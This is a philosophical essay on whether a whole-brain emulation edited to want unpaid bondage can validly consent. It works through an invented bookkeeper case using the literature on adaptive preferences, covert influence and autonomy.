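# Consent to bondage from an uploaded mind edited to want it

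## Uploaded minds, edits and valid consent

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular person's brain into software. Anders Sandberg, an early writer on its ethics, describes the process in a passage that Chomanski quotes in *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022). The steps are to scan the brain's structure in detail, build a software model of its physiology, and run the model on suitable hardware, so that the model has essentially the same internal causal structure as the original brain. An upload, or emulation, is software that reproduces a person's brain closely enough to have that person's memories, character and abilities.

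Whoever holds an uploaded mind can edit it, which raises a problem about consent. Suppose an upload refuses to work for life without pay, and its owner changes its stored brain state until it gladly agrees. Does this agreement give the owner any right, and what does anyone owe the edited mind? No such case has occurred, but philosophers, doctors and courts have long argued about people whose agreement resulted from slavery, illness, indoctrination or oppression, and some of their conclusions apply here.

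*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulations, which match a system's outputs by any means, from emulations, which match them by implementing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could copy the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent a plausible answer. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. An uploaded mind is an emulation, so when it refuses to serve, it refuses for the reasons the person would have had.

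### Making and changing an upload

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, go through it layer by layer, record how its neurons connect, and load the result into a computer model. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until no biological neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would read the same detail from a living brain, though Chalmers did not expect imaging technology to make this possible soon. This method would leave two beings with the same past, one in the original body and one in the computer.

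A brain scan can be stored as data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes) before compression, which can shrink such data up to 128-fold. To run an upload, a computer repeatedly calculates the model's next state from its current state and its real or virtual sensory input. An operator can stop the process, start several copies, or go back to an earlier version. Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, imagines an emulation that risks its life, dies, and returns from a backup without the memories it had formed since the backup. Here, a saved scan means a stored copy of a person's brain state from before someone changed it. The original means the person before the change, whether in the body, as a running upload or as a stored scan.

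No one has uploaded a human being, and the most complete work by late 2026 concerned flies. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned the wiring map of one fruit fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simulated neurons and connected it, untrained, to a simulated body. The simulated fly got round obstacles to reach 95% of 32 odour sources, compared with 18% for a network in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. Much behaviour therefore follows from the wiring, but not all of it does. The neuron that triggers a fly's escape take-off could not drive its motor neuron until the researchers added by hand a stand-in for an electrical junction missing from the map. A working fly model is also not necessarily a copy of a particular fly. When a company announced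 in March 2026 that it had uploaded a fly, the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that a model without an individual's own memories or connection strengths is generic and not an upload. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single connections by 2025 was about a cubic millimetre, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe a map of all 86 billion neurons as not yet possible, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, puts human emulation a few decades away.

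An edit is a direct change to an upload's stored brain state that gives the upload no reasons or experiences. Arguing with people, paying them or wearing them down over years changes what they want through what they hear and undergo. An editor changes numbers in a file, and the upload resumes with different wants. Nobody knows which numbers an editor would need to change in a human brain, but the fly model offers a crude hint. Minnick and colleagues applied a learning rule that weakened one set of connections while the fly foraged, and the fly began to turn away from an odour it had been approaching. An editor would make the same change by writing the weaker values directly into the file.

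In another passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg wrote that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states, or copy it without detection. Chomanski also draws on the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who compare the manager of a simulated world to a god, able to adjust an inhabitant's psychology directly or return to a save point. Chomanski concludes that uploads would be more vulnerable than most other adults, because their survival would depend on people who could withhold what they need more or less at will.

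These questions matter morally only if an uploaded mind is conscious. Chalmers argues that it would be. He imagines replacing a brain's neurons one at a time with parts that do exactly the same job, so that the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness is absent at the end, either it vanished when one tiny part was replaced, which seems very unlikely, or it faded while the person went on sincerely reporting that nothing had changed, which would put a reasonable mind badly out of touch with its own experience. Chalmers finds it more plausible that consciousness stays throughout. Eric Mandelbaum, whose criticism Chomanski reports, thinks consciousness may instead depend on the particular hardware of neurons, perhaps on how they pass information between electrical and chemical form. A model at the level of whole neurons could then miss it. The dispute is unresolved, and the question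 about consent assumes that Chalmers is right.

Chalmers's view of personal identity matters less here. He is unsure whether an upload would be the same person as the one who was scanned, but the upload's refusal would count even if it were a new person with old memories. Whether the upload survives the edit does matter. On psychological theories of identity, a person lasts as long as their memory and other mental states continue in the right way. A narrow edit would then probably preserve the person, but a sweeping one might not. If it did not, somebody else would be giving consent afterwards, and the owner would have done something closer to getting rid of one worker and creating another.

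### What consent does

Valid consent is agreement that succeeds in permitting what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A surgeon who cuts open an unwilling patient commits a serious assault, but the same cut wrongs nobody if the patient has agreed to it. Consent covers only what the person agreed to, and it does not make the act sensible or kind. A patient can validly consent to a pointless operation that the surgeon might still do better to refuse.

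Bondage here means service that the worker has no right to leave. It is a strange thing to agree to, because people can usually withdraw their consent. Someone who agrees to bondage permits today's work, as anyone who agrees to work unpaid for a day does, but also tries to give up the power to refuse tomorrow. One could hold that the agreement to a day's unpaid work is valid and the agreement to bondage void, and some philosophers would say that bondage agreements are void for anyone, edited or not.

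The usual conditions for valid consent, most familiar from medicine, are competence, information and voluntariness. A competent person can understand the choice, weigh it and communicate a decision. An informed person knows the facts relevant to the choice, such as what will happen, the risks and the alternatives. A voluntary choice is free of force, threats and other controlling pressure. How much each condition requires is disputed, especially for an uploaded mind.

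### Mara's week

In an invented example, a firm scans Mara, a bookkeeper, on Monday and runs her upload. In a recorded interview, the firm asks the upload to keep its accounts for the rest of her existence, without pay and without the right to leave. She refuses. The firm then edits her, and when it offers the same contract on Friday, she signs gladly. Her reasoning is intact. She spots mistakes in a ledger as quickly as before, and she can explain each clause of the contract and what she gives up by signing. The firm keeps the Monday scan.

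The story has three variants.

- **Untold.** The firm says nothing about the edit. Mara supposes that she has thought the offer over and come round.
- **Told.** Before she signs, the firm explains what it did and plays her the Monday interview. She watches herself refuse, says she is glad to be rid of that attitude, and signs.
- **Agreed beforehand.** Mara would not serve as she was, but before the edit she agreed to let the firm make it, knowing what she would want afterwards.

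Edited Mara seems to pass every test. No examiner who looked only at her understanding and logic would find her incompetent. She has read the contract, nobody threatens her on Friday, and she would object if a friend tried to take the pen away.

The untold variant seems the easiest to fault, because Mara lacks a fact that most people would want before signing away their freedom. The firm could reply that informed consent requires information only about the thing agreed to, and that hardly anyone knows what caused their own wants. A patient who picks a surgeon because he looks like her late father has still consented to the operation. This reply is weak, because the fact was hidden from Mara on purpose and she can fairly complain that she would have wanted to know it. She loses that complaint in the told variant, where she learns everything and signs anyway. But an editor who can make her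 want the work can also make her unbothered by how she came to want it, and disclosure then protects her very little.

The usual conditions for valid consent mainly rule out consent obtained by threats or lies. A robber's threat worsens the victim's options and a swindler's lie gives her false beliefs, but neither changes what she wants. If a firm edits an uploaded mind to want bondage, the mind will then agree without being threatened or deceived.

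A critic will say that voluntariness has to cover the whole week, which seems right but incomplete. Parents, schools, hormones and advertisers also shape what people want, mostly without asking, and if every unchosen cause spoiled consent, nobody could agree to anything. The critic therefore has to explain what is special about the edit. It may be that the change bypassed Mara's judgement, that the firm made it for its own benefit, or that she had already said no. These reasons need not occur together. Suppose a storage fault had altered her in exactly the same way without the firm's knowledge. The change would still have bypassed her judgement, and she would still have refused on Monday, but the firm would not have manufactured the agreement it now relies on. Anyone who finds the Friday signature more worthy of respect in that case thinks that the firm's part in the edit matters, in addition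 to the edit's effect on Mara's mind.

If Mara agreed to the edit beforehand, the validity of her later consent depends mostly on that earlier agreement, which must itself meet the conditions for valid consent. It may not, because the firm controlled the hardware she ran on and could have switched her off. Chomanski points out that adults often make themselves dependent on others, as airline passengers do, and that this is acceptable partly because they choose it; an upload has no say in being created dependent. In the example, the firm makes no threats, so that the edit can be judged separately, but a real upload in Mara's position might feel pressured to agree even without an explicit threat.

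### Whose want is it?

Part of the disagreement about Mara is over whether the wish to serve is really hers. A first-order want is a want to do something or for something to happen, such as a smoker's want for a cigarette. A higher-order want is a want about one's wants, such as the smoker's wish not to crave one. If the firm had given Mara only the first-order want to serve, she would be drawn to the contract and appalled at being drawn to it. But edited Mara also wants to be someone who wants to serve, and on reflection she approves of her situation, an attitude philosophers call endorsement.

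Autonomy means governing one's life by values that are one's own, and there are three main kinds of account of what makes them so.

On a structural account, a want is a person's own if it fits her present higher-order wants or values, however she came to have it. Edited Mara's wish to serve is her own on this account.

On a historical account of autonomy, whether an uploaded person's consent to bondage is valid depends partly on how she came to want it. If a technician wrote that want into her brain state, her consent may be invalid even if she now approves of the want wholeheartedly.

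On a substantive account, some wants or conditions, such as subjection to a master, are incompatible with autonomy however they arose, so Mara's wish would not be autonomous even if she had come to it unaided after ten years of thought.

The structural account has the awkward consequence that the firm benefits from editing more thoroughly, since a half-edited Mara who hates her craving is less autonomous than one with no resistance left. Defenders of the historical account must explain how editing differs from upbringing. The substantive account avoids both difficulties, but it implies that some people's considered choices do not count as self-government, even when they have thought hard about their lives. Two older debates bear on the choice between these accounts. One is about adaptive preferences, which people have because their options were limited. The other is about the happy-slave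 objection, which holds that a theory must be wrong if it implies that a slave is free, autonomous or well off merely because the slave is content.

Whether a want is autonomous does not by itself settle whether consent based on it is valid. A smoker who wishes she did not crave cigarettes still validly consents when she buys a packet, and the shopkeeper may take her money. Perhaps a want that is not fully one's own is enough for small permissions like this, but not for giving up one's whole future. Perhaps, too, the person who implanted a want may not rely on consent that comes from it, even if a stranger could.

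### Four questions

People who argue about Mara easily slide from one question to another, and there are four that need separate answers.

The question of valid consent is whether she permitted anything by signing on Friday. The answer may be partial, for instance that she permitted Friday's work and nothing beyond it.

In the untold and told variants, the firm edited Mara's mind without her permission. The edit itself seems wrong even if the signature that followed was valid. Similarly, a burglar who breaks in and then persuades the householder to lend him a car may have validly borrowed the car, but he still broke in. It is harder to say whether Mara's later approval could excuse the edit, because the edit produced that approval.

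Edited Mara enjoys her days and gets what she wants. Someone who thinks welfare consists in pleasant experience, or in getting what one wants, may have to say that her life is going well, while someone who counts freedom among the things that make a life good will disagree. Neither answer shows whether she consented, because a patient's health can improve after an operation performed against his will, and people can validly agree to things that ruin them.

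Even if the signature is worthless and the edit was a serious wrong, it does not follow that a court should order the firm to restore Mara as she was on Monday. The court could free the edited mind from the contract, have her paid for her work and leave her wants as they are, though she might then keep working on the ledgers. It could have the saved scan run, which would bring back a woman who never agreed to any of this but leave two Maras with a claim to the same name and past. Or it could have the edit reversed, but a technician would then once more be altering the mind of someone who, when asked, said no.

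## The fox and the grapes: wants that shift to fit the options

In La Fontaine's version of an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe red grapes at the top of a trellis. He cannot reach them, so he declares them too green and fit only for louts. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), took the fox as his model of what he called adaptive preference formation, in which a person comes to value something less because they cannot have it, without intending or noticing the change.

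Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, which in the form he discussed judges policies by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he cannot reach them, so his opinion is a poor reason for giving them to someone else.

Consent has the same problem. Suppose the fox sincerely tells the vineyard's owner to keep the grapes. The owner can cite that waiver, but the fox may have given it because of the owner's fence. Edited Mara's signature looks rather like the fox's waiver, though her want arose differently.

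### Adaptation and similar processes

Elster's earlier essay, also called *Sour grapes* (1982), distinguishes adaptation from several processes that people easily confuse with it. In adaptation, a person finds it hard to live with wanting many things they cannot have, and a psychological drive relieves the tension without their noticing. In what Elster calls character planning, a person understands why they are frustrated and deliberately changes what they want, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. The results can differ too. A man in a less than perfect marriage may plan his character by learning to appreciate his wife's good points, or he may adapt by dwelling on the defects of the women who turned him down. Adaptation tends to go too far, so that people want less than they could have. In most cases, though, one can tell the two apart only by finding out how the want arose.

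Learning changes wants as well. Elster imagines a farm labourer who moves to the city reluctantly and comes to prefer it. Going back to the farm will not by itself undo that preference if he has learned what city life is like, but it will if he has merely got used to the city. Elster therefore uses reversibility to distinguish adaptation from learning, although he grants that addiction, like learning, can be irreversible.

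Precommitment means limiting one's own options on purpose. Some people marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They limit their options because of what they already want, whereas in adaptation people's wants change to fit options that are already limited. Elster warns that precommitment can turn into adaptation, since a person may go on wanting what they chose only because they can no longer choose otherwise.

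Wishful thinking changes a person's view of the facts, as when an employee who misses a promotion wrongly decides that his superiors fear his ability. If he decides instead that the top job is not worth having, that is sour grapes in Elster's sense. The fox is an awkward example of sour grapes because he seems to be wrong about the grapes. The philosopher Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), thinks this false belief is what makes the fox so plainly irrational. A fox who only stopped wanting grapes would not have a false belief about them.

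Finally, other people may manipulate someone's wants. Elster considered the idea that rulers keep their subjects content in this way, but he doubted that they could do it deliberately. In his view, subjects adapt because constant frustration would be unbearable, and the rulers' benefit from this does not explain it.

### Was Mara's want adapted?

Mara's want to serve came from a technician's edit, not from adaptation to her options. On Monday she could refuse, and she did. She wanted not to serve and was not serving, so she had no frustration for a psychological drive to relieve. Her options narrowed only after the edit, when she signed.

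Her want would also behave differently from an adapted one. Suppose that on Saturday the firm cancels the contract and offers her a salary and the right to leave with a month's notice. If she had adapted to a life without pay, she might well start to want pay once she could have it, as the fox might want the grapes if someone brought a ladder. Edited Mara would turn the offer down, because the values written into her file do not depend on what the firm is offering. In this respect her want resembles a learned one, although it came from an edit. An inspector who tested for adapted wants by giving uploads more options would find nothing wrong with her.

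In Elster's scheme, editing an upload to want bondage is manipulation. He discusses manipulation only briefly, writing that it "can be condemned out of hand on grounds of autonomy". He could be brief partly because he doubted that rulers could create contentment on purpose, but a firm that can write to an upload's brain state can do so.

When people adapt, they change because it brings them relief, so the change does at least something for them, whereas Mara changed because the firm wanted a bookkeeper it did not have to pay. Adaptation also need not involve a wrong. The fox's grapes may simply grow too high, though people often adapt to options that others have unjustly closed. But someone who adapts may first go through years of frustration, which the edit spared Mara, so a person who cares mainly about suffering could prefer the edit. For consent, however, the firm's part in making the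 want matters more than the frustration she was spared.

The two processes can also occur together. A firm could leave an upload's particular wants alone, strengthen its general tendency to stop wanting what it cannot have, and then withdraw its pay. The upload would then lose its desire for pay through its own psychology. Its contentment would be adaptive in Elster's sense, even though the firm had engineered it.

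### The freedom to refuse

Elster also wanted a way to recognise adapted wants in practice. He started from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that if freedom were the ability to do what one wants, a ruler could make people freer by conditioning them to want less. Elster replied that a free person is free to do what they autonomously want, but he could not say what makes a want autonomous. In *The Market and the Forum* (1986) he repeated that he had no positive definition and instead listed a few processes that make wants less autonomous, including adaptation, conformity and an obsession with novelty.

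Elster's practical safeguard is the freedom to do otherwise. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, is free not to do it, and knows all this, then a lack of alternatives cannot have produced the want. He adds, as a weaker sign, that someone who wants many things they cannot have has probably not adapted to their situation in general, so their other wants are less suspect.

Mara passes this test on Friday, since she knows that she may refuse to sign. She may also have many wishes she cannot fulfil, since the firm altered only her attitude to the contract. But Elster claimed only that passing the test rules out adaptation. He allowed that a want which passes might still come from "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms". A law requiring firms to give every upload a real chance to refuse would protect uploads from having to settle for the only option, but not from being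 edited.

Mara's freedom on Friday may also be worth less than it appears, because a firm that edited her after one refusal could do so after another. Once she has signed, she is not free to leave, so Elster's safeguard can no longer rule out adaptation. If she is still glad to be serving in ten years, that may be partly because she cannot stop.

Elster tentatively proposed a more formal condition as well. Let S₁ and S₂ be the options open to a person at two times, and let P₁ and P₂ be their strict preferences at those times, so that x P₁ y means that they prefer x to y when the options are S₁. The condition is that there should be no x and y for which

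x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

A person may start or stop caring about the difference between two things, but should not reverse which one they prefer merely because the options have changed. In Elster's example, a free civilian would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he prefers being a guard to being a prisoner, and even to being free.

Mara's preferences reverse in this way between Monday, when she ranks refusing above signing, and Friday, when she ranks signing higher. But both options are open on both days, so S₁ and S₂ are the same and no change in her options can explain the reversal. The reversal alone does not show that anything went wrong, because a good argument for signing could have had the same effect, so we also need to know what happened between the two days.

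In *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), Luc Bovens argues that the difference lies in the resulting preferences, which are coherent after character planning but not after sour grapes. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011), the philosopher Ben Colburn explains that, on this view, someone like the fox changes his ranking of particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. A clumsy edit might leave Mara in this state, convinced that bookkeepers deserve wages but unable to explain why she should be an exception. A skilled editor would also change her general view of wages, which would make her preferences coherent.

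### Colburn on covert influence

Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptation undermines autonomy, but thinks Elster never explained why. If autonomy is defined as whatever remains after removing the bad processes, it cannot also explain why those processes are bad. The fact that adaptation is unconscious is not enough to explain the problem either, since people rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, and these wants do not threaten their autonomy.

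On Colburn's account, people are autonomous when they decide for themselves what is valuable and live accordingly. They fail to decide for themselves when they are under covert influence, where the explanation for a commitment must stay hidden from them because it would stop being the right explanation if they knew it. The fox cannot keep thinking the grapes are sour if he knows that his only reason for thinking so is that they are out of reach. But a character planner knows why their wants are changing.

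Colburn illustrates the idea with an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience begin to want some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice, but an observer who knows about the frames will say the advertisements caused the want. If the cinema then tells the audience about the frames, their explanation has to change. Some will find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, while others will disown the want, which then becomes an unwelcome craving.

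In the variant where Mara is not told about the edit, she is like an audience member who has not heard about the frames. Asked why she is signing, she might say that she loves an orderly ledger and has little use for money. Anyone who knows about the edit will attribute her signature to it, whatever reasons she gives. On Colburn's account, she is not deciding for herself, and her wish to serve is not autonomous.

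In the variant where she is told about the edit, the influence is no longer covert, so this objection to her autonomy no longer applies. She may still not be autonomous, because Colburn treats freedom from covert influence as necessary for autonomy and leaves open whether it is sufficient. But the edit is the same in both variants, and a single conversation determines whether the objection applies. That is hard to accept on a historical account of autonomy, and easier on a structural one.

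A partial disclosure would not be enough. If the firm had also edited her to be unbothered by the news and hadn't told her, she would not know what made her calm. It is also unclear which reasons should count as her own. Mara may have enjoyed bookkeeping on Monday but cared more about her wages and her freedom. If the edit only removed those concerns, the reasons she gives on Friday are ones she already had, and she could examine each of them without finding any that the edit had added.

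In *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011), Donald Bruckner argues that Colburn fails to show that anything is wrong with a preference formed in this way. He also points out that what causes a preference to begin may differ from what causes it to continue. This distinction complicates Mara's case, because sour grapes work only while the person is unaware of them, whereas an edit does not depend on secrecy. The technician's edit explains how Mara came to want the contract whether or not she hears about it. On a strict reading of Colburn's definition, the explanation was therefore never *necessarily* hidden, and Mara is free of covert influence even if no one tells her about the edit.

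Colburn could answer that he is asking why she holds the want now. Her own reasons can explain why she keeps it only after she knows about the edit. This reading fits the cinema example better than the strict one does and preserves the difference between the two variants. Even so, a firm that edits uploads openly may be doing something just as bad as one that edits them secretly, and covert influence cannot be what is wrong with the open editing.

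The variant in which Mara agreed beforehand resembles a case that Colburn mentions in a note. Someone who has tried and failed to change their own wants might ask an expert to change them by covert methods. This can still be character planning, because the person openly decides to use those methods. Colburn adds that such planning supports autonomy only if the person would, on reflection, approve of the kind of character they are aiming for. A bookkeeper who is bored by her work and asks an editor to make her enjoy it could easily meet this condition. But Mara might have agreed for some other reason, perhaps because the firm offered her family money, while thinking it a bad thing to become a contented servant. She would then have chosen the edit knowingly without approving of the character it gave her.

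### In defence of adaptation

La Fontaine ends the fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Breakey finds a serious case for the fox's policy, though not for his false belief, in the ancient Stoics and Epicureans. They held that happiness depends heavily on having one's wants fulfilled, so it is unwise to keep a want that is unlikely to be met. Such a want brings disappointment and worry, can be unpleasant in itself, and takes time and effort away from wants that could be met. Breakey repeats the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's observation that children who wish they could fly are better off when they give up the wish.

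Breakey also thinks Elster distinguished too sharply between adaptation and character planning. Few people follow a Stoic training programme, but many burn old photographs after a love affair or tell themselves to make the best of things. They are shaping their own ends to some degree, and Breakey sees no reason to deny them all credit for it.

Bruckner had already proposed a test in 2009. As Breakey reports it, an adapted preference is rational, however it began, if the person would endorse it after examining it. Bruckner later added that the person must reflect on how the preference formed as well as on its content.

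The Stoic argument gives the firm little support. Stoics advise people to give up hopeless wants for the sake of their own happiness, but Mara's wish on Monday not to serve became hopeless only when the firm decided to make it so. If she had known that the firm would never let her go, a Stoic might have told her to accept this. But he could say so without thinking the firm was right to keep her, just as one can tell a prisoner to make the best of an unjust sentence.

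Bruckner's test is more favourable to the edit. Told Mara passes because she considers both the want and its origin, and approves. Untold Mara also passes, because the test depends on what she *would* think if she examined the matter, and told Mara's approval shows that she would approve. Bruckner and Colburn therefore disagree about untold Mara. Her preference is rational on Bruckner's test even though nobody has told her where it came from, but on Colburn's account it is not autonomous until somebody does.

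But a preference can deserve respect without giving any rights to whoever instilled it. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly as a child. She is now grown up and free of them, and she loves the game. Forbidding her to play would harm her, even though her love of tennis came from exploitation. Taking away edited Mara's ledgers might harm her in the same way. But Amy's love of tennis does not entitle her parents to her prize money, and Mara's love of bookkeeping does not entitle the firm to her unpaid labour.

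The comparison is more troubling if Amy's parents also trained her to want to hand over the prize money. One could let her play and still think her parents should not take the money. Similarly, a court could free Mara from the contract and let her keep working on the ledgers. She would object that she wants the contract as well as the work. She endorses both on reflection, so Bruckner's test gives no reason to respect one wish and disregard the other.

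## The woman who eats too little: consent shaped by injustice

In some patriarchal communities, wives undereat so that their husbands and sons can have more. Philosophers who write about consent often discuss a young woman raised in such a community. Her household has enough food for everyone, but she leaves so much of it to the men that they eat more than they need while she goes malnourished. The community treats wives who take a full share harshly. Yet she values the sacrifice, prefers to make it, defends it when outsiders question her, and does not describe herself as giving in to pressure.

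Unlike the fox, who once wanted the grapes, she may never have wanted an equal share. She also wants what she does partly because the people around her treat her unjustly, whereas the fox simply couldn't reach the grapes. In this second respect she is closer to Mara.

The economist Amartya Sen did much to bring such cases into development ethics, the study of what poor countries should aim for and how outsiders may help. Some scholars doubted that the idea of personal welfare applied to a village woman in India, because if asked about her own welfare she might find the question unintelligible or answer it for her whole family. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argued instead that inequality often survives "by making allies out of the deprived", and that a habit of thinking only of the family helps to keep women's share of food and medical care small. Like Elster, he thought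 that whether people's wants are satisfied is a poor measure of how they are doing, because those who see no prospect of change learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what seems possible. Sen preferred to ask what a person is able to do and be, for instance whether she can be well nourished and avoid preventable illness.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum repeats one of Sen's examples. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, a public health institute asked people near Calcutta about their health. 45.6% of widowers called their health ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally worse fed and in worse health. Nussbaum also describes women she met in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they had not thought of themselves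 as malnourished and had felt no anger about their condition. Afterwards they petitioned the local government for water and electricity, and they would not have gone back.

Nussbaum argues that even if someone could engineer people to be reliably content with a very low standard of living, that would not settle what is good or right. On her view and Sen's, edited Mara lacks something important if she cannot leave her job, however cheerful she is. But this is a claim about Mara's welfare, and it does not settle whether she consented. Sen separates well-being from agency because people pursue many goals besides their own good, as when a mother knowingly goes hungry for her children.

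### Khader's warning about agency

The philosopher Serene Khader thinks critics of such preferences are too quick to doubt the people who hold them. Her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, redefines adaptive preferences as those that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people form in conditions that do not support it, and that we believe people might give up after examining them and living in better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader does not require that people form these preferences unconsciously or that the preferences be irrational. She also avoids saying that bad conditions cause them, because that would make the people who have them sound like mere victims.

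Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They may mistake a choice for a deep preference when the person is only making the best of a bad situation. This would be true of the young woman if she would gladly eat more were it not for the neighbours. They may also overlook a trade-off that others have imposed, as when a woman risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and her safety if she refused unprotected sex. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of flourishing for deprivation.

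Khader also denies that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. She argues that treating them this way locates the problem in people's attitudes rather than their deprivation, and encourages outsiders to make decisions for them. Most people with such preferences neglect their own good only in some areas of life. Jayamma, a brick-kiln worker whom Nussbaum interviewed, fiercely defended her bodily integrity, for example, but accepted lower pay than men for heavier work. Khader wants development workers to build on whatever resistance they find and to work out with the women themselves what would improve their lives.

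The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this gets the argument backwards. Even if it is rude and useless to tell the young woman that her want is not her own, the claim could still be true. This seems right, because whether a want is autonomous is a separate question from how to treat the person who has it.

Khader's definition also fits edited Mara badly. A life of unpaid service that she cannot leave is presumably inconsistent with basic flourishing, and a firm that edits people who refuse to serve hardly provides good conditions. But her want fails the third part of the definition, because the firm edited her so thoroughly that neither reflection nor better conditions would change it. Khader was writing about people who keep some capacity to reconsider, and had no reason to allow for such an edit.

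Her warning about agency applies better to edited Mara, who can argue, plan and spot mistakes. Anyone who wants to help Mara should talk to her first. But the firm could also use the warning to accuse anyone who doubts the contract of treating Mara as incompetent. A critic therefore needs a way to doubt Mara's consent without doubting her competence.

### Enoch on rights and preferences

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) begins by asking why consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. He answers that people need the power to give permission in order to run their own lives. If a woman's agreement made no difference to who may touch her or use her belongings, she would have little control over large parts of her life. Consent matters mainly because autonomy does, so we should expect consent to lose force where autonomy is missing.

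Enoch divides autonomy into sovereignty, which is having the final say over some matter, and nonalienation, which is living in accord with one's own deep commitments. They usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. Suppose a smoker is deeply committed to quitting but keeps giving in, so a friend throws her cigarettes away. The friend brings her life closer to her commitments but takes a decision away from her.

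The young woman is sovereign over her meals, because she decides what to eat and anyone who forced her to eat more would be overriding her. So if she lacks autonomy, she must lack nonalienation. That is puzzling, because she is wholly committed to the sacrifice.

On a structural account such as Harry Frankfurt's (1971), the woman's autonomy is intact, because she wants to undereat, wants to have that want, and approves of herself for having it, with no dissent at any level. Enoch thinks this full endorsement makes her less autonomous, since it may only show how deeply she has been shaped. A follower of Frankfurt could reply that if no part of her objects, there is no self whose autonomy anyone has violated. Enoch concedes that this reply is consistent but finds it depressing, because oppression that shaped someone completely would then not violate her autonomy. He would accept it only if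 he had no better account.

He also denies that the trouble lies in what she wants. Another woman might give up food for her husband purely out of love, in a society that didn't expect her to, and her want could well be autonomous. And if someone used unjust means to replace a man's bad wants with good ones, the new wants would be admirable but not fully his.

Enoch turns to the history of the want. Every want has causes outside the person, so he needs to say which causes matter. Other philosophers have listed some, such as coercion and manipulation, and tried to define them without using moral ideas. Enoch doubts that they can, and adds that a list would not explain what its items have in common. He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if violations of the person's own rights shaped it in the appropriate way. The young woman's community routinely violates her rights,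 and those violations lead her to want to undereat. When she acts on that want, her oppressors are indirectly shaping her life. This criticism doesn't apply to the fox's contempt for the grapes, because no violation of his rights caused it. But if the grapes had been his and Aesop had moved them out of reach, the fox's change of heart would also have been nonautonomous.

Enoch offers this as a sufficient condition for a shortfall in autonomy, not as a definition of autonomy. A false belief or an inner conflict can also make a want less autonomous, even if nobody has been unjust. He allows one exception, which is that people can sometimes make a want their own later, perhaps by learning how it arose and then endorsing it.

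The words "in the appropriate way" exclude some cases. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and held for years in a room with little but a piano. He comes to love playing and still loves it after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice and led to this love, but its injustice seems irrelevant. Enoch admits he cannot say exactly what separates this case from the young woman's.

When injustice has shaped a preference in the appropriate way, consent based on that preference may lack its full force. Enoch describes a teenager who dreams of composing, finds that she lacks the talent, and comes to prefer philosophy. If she then lets somebody have her instruments, he may take them. But if she changed her mind because someone lied to her about her talent, Enoch thinks her permission may not fully count, even if someone other than the liar takes the instruments. By the same reasoning, if a second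 firm hired edited Mara on the first firm's terms, her consent would not gain full force just because the second firm had no part in the edit, though that firm might be less to blame if it did not know about it.

This doesn't imply that the young woman lacks agency or responsibility. Enoch sets those questions aside and says the fault lies in her situation. A critic of Mara's contract can say the same about Mara.

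### The activist and the circle

Pettigrew (2024) makes two objections to Enoch in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* The first is a counterexample. A gay man in a severely homophobic society prides himself on solving his problems alone. He cannot stop street attacks or police intimidation on his own, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to value their shared work, until it gives his life much of its meaning. He would now rather defeat homophobia with his allies than single-handedly, even if he could do it alone. Oppression produced this preference by closing off the option he used to favour, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call his choices nonautonomous.

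In a companion example, a society lets boys grow up without criticism because it credits them with innate wisdom, while it corrects girls who are selfish or cruel. The men turn out badly, but the women develop good values. Those values come from an unjust upbringing, yet Pettigrew is reluctant to say that the women therefore lack autonomy.

Not everyone will share his judgement about the activist. Khader (2020) reports that feminist philosophers disagree about a similar figure, the victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement. Some treat such a person as a model of autonomy and others as a central example of its loss. Enoch might also say that the activist resembles the pianist, since oppression pushed him into the group but he came to value the work for what he found in it. That reply is plausible, but it relies on the least clear part of Enoch's condition.

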